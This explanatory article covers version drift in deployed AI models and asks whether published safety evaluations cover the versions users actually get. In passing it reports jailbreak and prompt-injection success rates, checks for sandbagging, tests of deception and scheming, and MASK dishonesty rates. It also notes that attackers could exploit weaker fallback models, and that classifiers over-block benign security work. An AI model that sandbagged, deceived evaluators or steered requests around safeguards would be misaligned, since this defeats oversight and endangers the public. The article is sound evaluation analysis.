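# Version drift in deployed AI models, and whether safety evaluations cover the versions people use

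## What is a version of a deployed AI model?

Version drift is a difference in behaviour between versions of an AI model offered under the same name. It can appear over time, when a developer updates a product, or at a single moment, when two customers choose the same name and receive different builds. Version drift matters mainly because developers and outside testers publish safety test results under a model's name. Regulators, businesses and ordinary users then rely on those results, even though the version in use may differ from the one tested.

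The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and it often comes from automated learning on data. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces and content filters. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are systems in this sense. Here, "served system" means everything that shapes the answer a user gets, and a "version" is one particular configuration of it. Strictly, a change to any component makes a new version, even if the name users see stays the same.

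### The path of one message

Suppose someone opens a chat app, picks a model from the menu and asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The order of the steps that produce the answer differs between products, and developers publish only parts of their designs, but their help pages and release notes document most of the components.

Software called a router first decides which model will answer, and the user's menu choice is only one of its inputs. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at a medium setting. The content of a conversation can also affect the choice. According to an October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work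 through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI then retrained a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle distress better, and redirected many of those conversations to it. A distressed user could therefore have received answers from a different model after the change without selecting a new one.

The served system next places a system prompt, a block of the developer's standing instructions, ahead of the user's question. Anthropic's apps use one at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company updates this text periodically, but the updates do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic publishes one core prompt for each current model, but not the other prompts used in chats with web search turned on. A system prompt can visibly change a model's manner. In January 2026, OpenAI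 used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational without changing the model's name.

Then an input classifier, a smaller AI system, checks the request for dangerous content. On Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, classifiers check every request along with the files, web results and stored memories that accompany it, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that in the apps, a less capable model from the Opus line normally takes over and a notice tells the user, while in the API, the request stops unless the customer has configured a fallback. Anthropic can also change which requests the classifiers block. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, produced new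 training data from them and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The person with the question about medicines might have selected Fable 5 in both July and mid-August, but received an answer from an Opus model the first time and from Fable 5 the second.

If the classifier lets the request through, it reaches the weights. These are the numbers, often many billions, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to a given text. They do not change while the model answers, but the developer can replace them with a new set. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a base model and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring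 responses more likely. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in ChatGPT, all under the name GPT-4o.

A model's weights produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is partly random, the same weights can give two different answers to the same question. The operator also sets how long a reasoning model works before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also reduced a third, called Extended, by mistake, so users who chose that setting got less thinking than before until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

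The model may also use tools. If its output contains a request for a web search or a calculation, the served system carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then continues. The available tools can change. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it removed canvas, a feature for writing and coding, from that model. Finally, an output classifier can check the answer as it appears and stop it, which is why Fable users occasionally see a response end midway.

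### Snapshots, aliases and rollouts

Training produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points, and the developer chooses one to release. A snapshot is a release with a fixed identifier that the provider promises not to change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a documentation page for programmers, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". Requesting a snapshot by its identifier is called pinning. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. For example, according to the GPT-5.6 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

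Aliases and snapshots are easy to confuse because a name's format doesn't show which it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. An alias can also point to many releases over time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

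Pinning a model fixes its weights, but other parts of the version can still change. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said in a comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that OpenAI never silently changes a model in the API, with one openly declared exception, `chatgpt-4o-latest`. Anthropic also promises fixed weights for each identifier, but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". Most of these differences may well be minor, but retraining the biology classifier, which is one such component, was not a small change for people asking about biology. In *For Model Control & Metadata*, a developer forum thread, an Apple engineer confirms that apps cannot pin the model built into the company's devices, which changes with operating system updates, and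 advises developers to run their own evaluations to catch regressions.

A model's behaviour can also depend on where people use it. A surface is a product through which people reach a model, such as a chat app, a coding agent or an API. A host is a company that serves another developer's model, such as a big cloud provider. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so Abraham and Bucknall count the two as different served behaviour from the same underlying model.

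Software companies rarely give an update to everyone at once, and AI developers have adopted their methods. In a staged rollout, the new version goes to a growing share of users or machines. The small first group, called the canary, is used to expose faults before they spread. An A/B test also gives a new version to a small group, but to compare it with the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A rollback returns users to the earlier version. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a days-old snapshot of its o4-mini model after monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content.

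### Layers of change and forms of drift

Abraham and Bucknall sort all these changes into layers. At the model layer, the weights change through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computation). The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, tools, routing, the computing budget for each answer, document retrieval and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and an API, and switching from one model to another mid-session. Most of the changes along the path of the medicines question are in the system layer, where a pinned identifier gives little protection.

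Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change at any layer that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not disclose. OpenAI's new personality for GPT-5.2 Instant was not a silent update, because the company announced it. An unannounced change to a safety classifier would be one if it materially affected users' experience, even if the model's weights stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall also used a scorecard to investigate how often providers disclose enough for outsiders to follow changes.

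One of the two forms of drift is a change over time in the version a single user gets. In October 2026, people who had left the ChatGPT menu on "Latest" were moving to GPT-6, according to the edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* current at the time. By early December, the same setting gave GPT-6.2 to those whose menu included it. Someone who never opened the menu would have gone through both changes.

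In the other form, users have different versions at the same time. In that same week of December, people with the older menu were still getting GPT-6. This can also happen when no update is being rolled out. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) states that in August 2026 the company changed GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary conversation but not in its Work and Codex products. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls the two versions "August" and "July" to distinguish them. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards.) Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services "to follow", so for a time a customer's safeguards depended on which company's service they used.

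A tester needs a different method for each form. Repeating the same questions every week from one account will reveal change over time, but it can miss that another account or a cloud host provides a different version. To find such differences, the tester has to query several accounts and surfaces on the same day.

### What a safety evaluation describes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of a model or system, before or after deployment. Safety evaluations include dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could meaningfully help with tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Refusal tests measure how often the model declines harmful requests, and the better ones also check whether it wrongly declines harmless requests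 that sound alarming. Behavioural tests look for tendencies such as deception or sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Developers supplement these tests with red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and with informal spot checks by experienced staff.

Every safety evaluation runs on a particular configuration of weights, system prompt (if any), classifiers (on or off), tools and thinking budget. Strictly, the result describes only that configuration. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model weights, S is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and C is the context (users, task and human oversight). They give the hypothetical example of two clinical assistants with identical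 weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies. Testing M alone cannot reveal this difference.

This argument is logically hard to dispute, but it leaves open how large the differences are in practice, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. The models were tested first by direct request and then inside three kinds of scaffold, which is the surrounding software that organises a model's work. Averaged over models and tests, two of the scaffolds changed measured safety by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then merges the answers, lowered it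 by 7.3 points. Some of that drop is probably a measurement effect, because the splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and question format alone shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points.

The averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. On identical sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras concludes that safety needs testing in each specific configuration. That may be more testing than slight changes need, since these scaffolds rearrange a model's work far more than a revised system prompt does, and two of the three still had little average effect. But someone who uses one particular model can't tell from a small average whether that model's score changed a lot, or in which direction.

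Some results should still carry over from one version to another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. If testers measure the model's cybersecurity capabilities with the safeguards off, the finding should hold fairly well for both products. But we can infer very little about Mythos 5 from how often Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests. Similarly, a system prompt that makes a model chattier is unlikely to improve its knowledge of virology, though it could easily make the model more likely to flatter users. Whether an old result still applies seems to depend on what the test measured and which component has changed since, and users often know neither.

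## Why are several versions of one model live at once?

AI companies usually end up with several live versions of a model without planning to, because they improve one product and leave another alone, or because an update takes weeks to reach everyone. OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.6 in August 2026 are an unusually well documented example, because the company published a separate system card for them.

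### The July and August versions of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July 2026 as a family of three models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. On 6 August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names. These replaced the older GPT-5.5 Instant in Chat, the conversational part of ChatGPT. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its product for professional tasks, kept the July versions. OpenAI wrote that the updates "are distinct from, and do not replace" those versions.

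OpenAI said that only Chat would get the new Sol because it had optimised the model for everyday chats. The tuning was meant to produce more direct answers with less formatting, and to make the model correct users when agreeing wouldn't help. In OpenAI's example, a user asked about cycling to a San Francisco beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant gave a bulleted forecast and a caveat about coastal mist, while the new Sol answered in a few sentences that the rider should stay dry but would face a headwind. OpenAI did not explain why it left Work and Codex unchanged, but a programmer with an agent halfway through a large project probably has little use for chattier or terser answers, and might be annoyed if the agent suddenly behaved differently.

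A Plus subscriber could therefore have used two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on 7 August, the August one in Chat and the July one in Codex. Someone on the free plan might still have had GPT-5.5 Instant that day, because Luna was due to become the free default later in the week. The August Sol was available only in Chat, so a researcher who tested GPT-5.6 Sol through the API that month would have studied a different version from the one in the chat app. OpenAI deployed the August models with the same outer safeguards it had developed for the July ones.

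OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 in the autumn. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna went first to subscribers in Work and Codex, as Gangwar (2026) reported on 23 September in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented them as faster and more affordable ways to get the advances of GPT-6 Astra, the company's largest model, in areas such as coding and professional work. Chat received its own versions about two weeks later, and OpenAI again published a separate system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October and subtitled "October 2026 update". Many of the tests it lists suit a chat product, including those on mental health, answers for users under 18 and cases that users had flagged. Others check whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest about obstacles in its work.

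In the meantime, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* had announced an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol for coding, computer use and professional work. That upgrade got a new number, but the October update for Chat did not. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page of system cards also includes an addendum, dated 29 October, for a further update to GPT-6 Luna. Luna therefore had three documented releases in little more than five weeks, all called GPT-6 Luna. None of these was a silent update, but someone who knows only a model's name and number cannot tell which release they are using.

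### Rollouts and experiments

Even a single release can take weeks to reach everyone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. General release followed on 9 July, and Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are here* (2026) said access might take 24 hours. For up to a day, two people on the same plan could see different models in the same app.

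A/B tests keep two versions in service on purpose. They let a company measure how often a problem comes up in ordinary use and whether it differs between groups of customers, which a fixed set of test messages cannot show. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of measurement for sycophancy. In offline tests, which score each model's replies to a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

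Offline tests and online experiments can also disagree. In offline tests before the August 2026 release, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to handle conversations about self-harm worse than the model it replaced, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during "online experimentation". The company said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference. If that experiment worked like the earlier A/B tests, some people were using the August Sol before OpenAI announced it.

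Frequent updates make it harder to get all users onto the same version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and again in June before replacing it in August. A company that changes a model every month or so, tries each change on some users first and then releases it in stages will often have two versions in service. OpenAI notes in its system cards that it is "continually iterating on our models", so when it retests an older model for comparison, the scores can differ slightly from those it published before.

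### Moving aliases and pinned customers

When DeepSeek released DeepSeek V2.5 in 2024, it already offered two aliases, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder`. Abraham and Bucknall found in the company's changelog that DeepSeek pointed both aliases to the new model and kept both names for backward compatibility, so customers' existing programs continued to work.

The name `deepseek-chat` has been continuously available since May 2024, with ten documented releases over nineteen months, or roughly one every two months. Suppose a business built a customer service bot on `deepseek-chat` at the start, tested it for harmful answers and never changed the code. By the end of that period, DeepSeek would have replaced the model behind the bot nine times. The business might have welcomed each change, since newer models are usually more capable, but its test results would have described a model its customers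 had long since stopped using.

Like DeepSeek, Google's cloud service moves its auto-updating Gemini aliases to each new stable release, as Abraham and Bucknall note. Such an alias alone causes drift only over time, because everyone who uses it moves to the new version together. Several versions are live at once because other customers pin a specific version. OpenAI's API, for example, offers GPT-5 under the dated identifier `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and a company that has adjusted its prompts to that snapshot has good reason to keep using it. Five of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined documented an identifier that customers could pin.

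To keep that promise, the provider has to keep running the old weights alongside the new ones. The feature that protects customers from unexpected changes therefore also increases the number of versions in service.

### Routers and fallback models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered five models: a fast model (gpt-5-main in the system card), a model that reasons at length (gpt-5-thinking), a smaller "mini" version of each, and a still smaller "nano" version of the reasoning model. In ChatGPT, a router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once someone reached their usage limit, the mini versions handled the rest of their questions. Programmers could use the reasoning models, including the nano version,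 directly through the API.

Using a fast model for most questions and a slower one only for hard ones saves time and computation. It also means that two people with the same plan and menu setting can get answers from different weights.

The router itself kept changing, because OpenAI trained it continuously on signals from real use, including when people switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct. If many people who asked about tax got a quick answer, found it too shallow and switched to the reasoning model, the router could learn to send tax questions to that model straight away. The next person to ask about tax would get a different kind of answer, even though OpenAI had not released a new model or rewritten a prompt. Under the definition used here, each adjustment to the router creates a new version of the served system. Because the training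 is continuous, there is no obvious date when one version ends and the next begins, and so no natural moment to repeat a safety test.

The routing matters more when the models differ more. In one test, OpenAI added a known jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, to requests for help with non-violent crime. The reasoning model avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%, so the fast model failed about thirteen times as often. These prompts were attacks, so failure rates in ordinary conversations would have been far lower, but an attacker who managed to stay on the fast model would have had a noticeably easier target.

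OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to combine fast replies and reasoning in a single model. The August 2026 update did this for Plus and Pro subscribers in Chat, where one model now handles both instant replies and deeper reasoning, and a slider sets the reasoning time. The update also created a new difference between the versions in Chat and Codex.

Blocked requests can also lead to a change of model. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, and they can also interfere with harmless use. OpenAI therefore lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. A retry on Luna, a weaker model, would also change the safeguards. OpenAI added classifiers to Sol and Terra that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing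 it, but it does not list Luna among the models that have them.

### Chips and numerical precision

Two copies of the same weights can give different answers if they run in different number formats, because each format stores the weights with different precision. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits for each weight. MXFP4 uses only four, plus a scale factor shared by a block of 32 weights. Ignoring the sign, four bits allow just eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The computer multiplies these by the scale factor to recover an approximate weight. If the factor is one eighth, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.25, which is slightly closer than the next available value, 0.375.

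Hosts accept this loss of precision because it saves money. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes in BF16 but only about 64 in MXFP4, so it fits on fewer chips. Many of the rounding errors cancel out, but the rest slightly shift the probabilities of the next token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two candidates are nearly tied, a small shift can reverse their order. Each token affects all the later ones, so the rest of the answer can then change too.

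Running a model on different chips can have a similar but generally smaller effect, even with the same number format. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Chips divide up the long sums inside a model differently, so the same weights can produce slightly different probabilities on each.

Abraham and Bucknall describe the case of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which Together AI and Groq both host under the same name. Together AI states that it serves the model in MXFP4, a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. Groq's copy may well behave almost identically, since OpenAI released most of the weights in MXFP4, but customers can't confirm this from Groq's documentation. Of the seven hosts in the sample, only Together AI disclosed the precision of individual models. Abraham and Bucknall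 argue that the other six could do the same, because Together AI already does it for formats from four to sixteen bits.

### Hosts with their own schedules

When a developer also sells a model through a cloud provider, both companies have to act before a change reaches the provider's customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2*, the documentation for the models it released in November 2026, includes guides for using OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. A cloud provider's engineers have to fit each new model into the provider's own software for security, billing and content filtering. Providers also retire models on their own dates, sometimes months after the developer has withdrawn them from its API.

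Hosts differ in what they do with old versions. Groq automatically moves requests for Meta's older Llama models to newer variants, which keeps down the number of live versions. Replicate, another host, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents and keeps earlier versions available, so customers can return to the version they tested. A customer who left their software unchanged for a year could end up using a new model on Groq but exactly the same one on Replicate.

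Device makers can also keep an older version in use after a newer one is released. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, can pass a user's question to ChatGPT. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, Apple moved these requests from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with iOS 26. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but iOS 26 didn't come out until mid-September. For more than five weeks, someone who asked ChatGPT a question through Siri could get an answer from the older model, while the ChatGPT app on the same phone used the newer one.

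### How many versions exist at once

The number of versions multiplies when these causes combine. Suppose a developer has three snapshots of a model in service, from May, July and August. It offers the model on four surfaces: a chat app, a product for professional work, a coding agent and an API. Customers can reach it through three hosts (the developer and two cloud companies). The model also has two safeguard settings, one standard and one reduced for vetted security researchers. If every combination were possible, there would be 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions.

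Most of these combinations would never exist. The developer runs the chat app, the work product and the coding agent only on its own service, so the API alone is available from all three hosts. That leaves six pairings of surface and host instead of twelve, which cuts the total to 36. Each of the developer's three apps also uses one snapshot at a time. If each cloud company carries a single snapshot, and the developer offers reduced safeguards only in the coding agent and its own API, nine versions remain:

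| Surface | Host | Snapshot | Safeguards | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Developer | August | Standard | 1 |
| Work product | Developer | July | Standard | 1 |
| Coding agent | Developer | July | Standard or reduced | 2 |
| API | Developer | July | Standard or reduced | 2 |
| API | Developer | May | Standard | 1 |
| API | First cloud company | July | Standard | 1 |
| API | Second cloud company | May | Standard | 1 |

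Cost also limits how many versions stay live. To answer requests promptly, an operator has to keep a snapshot's weights in the memory of expensive chips even when few requests arrive, so it has a strong incentive to retire snapshots that hardly anyone uses.

The real number would still vary from week to week. A staged rollout or an A/B test in the chat app would add a tenth version while it lasted. The example also leaves out system prompts, thinking time, routing and numerical precision. Counting every difference in those could easily bring the total above 72, although many of the extra versions would behave almost identically.

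Traffic is much less evenly spread than the table might suggest, because most people use whatever a product gives them by default. OpenAI says 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and Luna has been the default model on the Free and Go plans since August. Use of the reasoning settings is also uneven. OpenAI ran its August safety evaluations at the lowest settings because these account for "the vast majority of usage". In the example, the version in the chat app would probably serve more people than the other eight combined. Its share of the computation could be much smaller than its share of users, because a coding agent may work for hours on one request.

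The versions with reduced safeguards would have very few users but would give them the most help with a cyberattack. A developer that chose which versions to test purely by traffic would therefore skip the ones where a stolen account could do the most damage.

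## Which version do published safety evaluations test?

A single system card often reports tests of several versions of a model. Some results come from a checkpoint saved before training ended, some from the released weights, and some from a variant without safeguards that ordinary customers never get. Developers now usually state which version each result comes from, but they may do so in a single sentence, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

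### The o1 card

OpenAI's card for o1, an early reasoning model released in December 2024, covered two checkpoints, `o1-near-final-checkpoint` and `o1-dec5-release`. According to the card's *Scope of testing* passage, OpenAI ran its standard safety evaluations, including tests of refusals and jailbreaks, on the release checkpoint. Outside red teamers and the staff who ran the "preparedness" evaluations, OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, used the near-final checkpoint. Between the two checkpoints, further training on the same base model made o1 better at following instructions and at producing the format a user asked for. OpenAI called these improvements incremental and judged that the results from the near-final checkpoint still applied.

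Many readers of OpenAI's o1 system card missed that some of its scores came from an earlier checkpoint of the model. On some benchmarks, o1 scored lower than its trial version, o1-preview, and the analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that those scores came from an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well, and that the released o1 was better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that this made matters worse, because tests meant to show whether o1 was too dangerous to release had measured a weaker model. Mowshowitz also believed that the refusal tests had not covered the released version, which conflicts with OpenAI's own account of the checkpoints.

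METR's tests of o1 give some support to the objection about capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave o1 long practical tasks and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. A model that is better at following instructions and formats should make fewer such mistakes. So even if the late training taught o1 no new chemistry or hacking, it could have raised the model's scores on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a "medium" risk rating in more areas than OpenAI had given it, but would have been surprised if it deserved a "high" one.

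### Near-final and final checkpoints

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that every evaluation in it used "a near-final release checkpoint", which goes further than OpenAI had with o1. xAI did not describe what it changed between that checkpoint and the release, so readers cannot judge whether the difference matters.

The system prompt is a bigger problem for one of the card's results. On MASK, a set of questions that puts models under pressure to lie, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning turned on. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the rate fell to 21%. xAI wrote in one passage that it had implemented this fix in Grok 4 Fast, but in another that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. It is therefore unclear which rate better describes the version people used.

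By the following spring, xAI had switched to testing the version it released. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results for the "final deployed checkpoint" unless it states otherwise. Outside evaluators still received an early snapshot, which they used to probe refusals and look for deception and scheming. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as a team of agents, and xAI mostly tested the single agent. When the user's message contained a jailbreak, the single agent answered 1% of harmful requests and the team answered 2%. xAI reported only the single agent's results for harmful agent tasks and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), although these were the worst results in that part of the card. The single agent carried out 30% of the harmful tasks, and 33% of the injection attacks succeeded.

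Anthropic's policy is similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports on the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified". Anthropic uses "snapshot" for any saved copy of the weights, including those saved partway through training. Outside evaluators may get other iterations, with or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in the section that summarises how Anthropic trained the model. The policy on snapshots probably continues too.

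Anthropic also runs some dangerous-capability tests at several points in training. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. For this check, Anthropic drew 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a further variant. A developer with scores from several snapshots can base its risk estimate on the highest. If three snapshots score 41%, 46% and 44% on a virology test and the developer releases the third, using 46% for the risk assessment makes an underestimate less likely.

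The highest score will usually be a little too high, because it partly reflects luck. If the three snapshots were equally capable and their measurement errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would on average exceed the true value by about 0.85 standard errors. That error is small enough to accept for the sake of caution about virology. The same method would be much less useful for refusal rates, because the highest or lowest could come from a snapshot that no customer ever uses.

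### Tests without safeguards

Evaluators often remove safeguards on purpose. If a model refuses every question about dangerous viruses, they can't tell how much it could help an attacker who later found a way around the refusals. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, to find out how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed. xAI removed Grok 4 Fast's safeguards to test its biological, chemical and hacking skills.

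Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure underlying capability and Fable to measure what the general public experiences. For one evaluation, on running political influence campaigns, it tested the helpful-only variant, which scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people.

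According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to make sure the model behaved acceptably on its own. The jailbreak tests also left out the classifiers that protect the model in production. For users under 18, however, OpenAI tested the model with its teen protections in place. It also tested conversations about self-harm and violence with an extra safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

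Because classifiers can block answers the model would have given, tests that leave them out should overstate how often users receive harmful answers and understate how often harmless requests are blocked. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. But in the same card, the company warned that Fable 5.1's classifiers would continue to block some benign uses because it had chosen a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. The Mythos result is therefore of little use for estimating how often Fable will interrupt ordinary security work.

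The system prompt can also improve a score. The safety instructions in claude.ai's prompt made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A company that builds a product on the API without similar instructions may not get the same benefit.

### Pro models without their own cards

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"), searched for public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro and found none. They had noticed the problem after accidentally running LAB-Bench, a set of tests of biology research skills, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a mistake that cost them $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than they expected, correctly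 answering 78.3% of the questions about scientific figures without tools, roughly what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored with tools. GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either, so they had no official result to compare with theirs.

The critics later corrected part of their argument after readers pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to use the same weights as Thinking, with software that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. If so, OpenAI did test the weights behind Pro, but published no safety results for the version people were paying extra for.

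One commenter suggested that OpenAI regards a model as safe with any scaffold if the model itself has passed its tests. This makes some sense, because anybody with API access can ask GPT-5.4 Thinking the same question twenty times and have it pick the best answer. A safety case that fails when users do this was inadequate from the start. But the argument works only if the tests of Thinking included a similar method, or if Thinking was so far below the danger level that the extra computation could not make it dangerous.

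OpenAI has sometimes tested the Pro versions of its models separately. It did so in its biological tests for GPT-5, explaining that Pro's extra computation can raise scores and that the reasoning model was already near the "High" threshold for biology. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally applied the base model's results to Pro, but tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could materially change the risk.

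### When an earlier result carries over

OpenAI reasoned that test results from an early o1 checkpoint should still hold for the release because the weights changed only slightly afterward. For a dangerous-capability test, we can conclude from the early result that the release is below the threshold for stronger safeguards if *s* + *d* < *T*, where *s* is the early checkpoint's score, *d* is the largest increase that the later changes could plausibly cause, and *T* is the threshold score. If the possible increase is 10 points and the threshold is 60%, an early score of 40% is low enough, but 55% is not.

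OpenAI's separate tests of GPT-5 Pro fit this reasoning because the model was close to the threshold. The hard part is usually estimating *d*. OpenAI described the late changes to o1 but did not estimate how much they could change a score. It could have made a rough estimate by running the cheaper tests on both checkpoints.

The inference is strongest when the base model is the same, the later change is small and narrow, and the test measures the most harmful things the model can do. Most of a model's knowledge of virology comes from its early training, so a little later training on formatting tables is unlikely to add to it. Good evaluators also use special prompts and tools to get the model's best performance, so a modest increase in cooperativeness should make less difference. METR's spurious failures show how this can go wrong, because if testers have not got the best performance out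 of the early checkpoint, later training may bring it out.

Refusals, sycophancy and an agent's conduct are different, because the last stages of training usually aim to change exactly these things. The comparisons in xAI's card for Grok 4.20 give some idea of how unevenly scores can move:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions answered correctly | 55% | not reported | 54% |
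| Biology questions relevant to weapons answered correctly | 87% | not reported | 91% |
| Questions about scientific figures answered correctly | 29% | not reported | 66% |
| Cooperation with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperation when the system prompt encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

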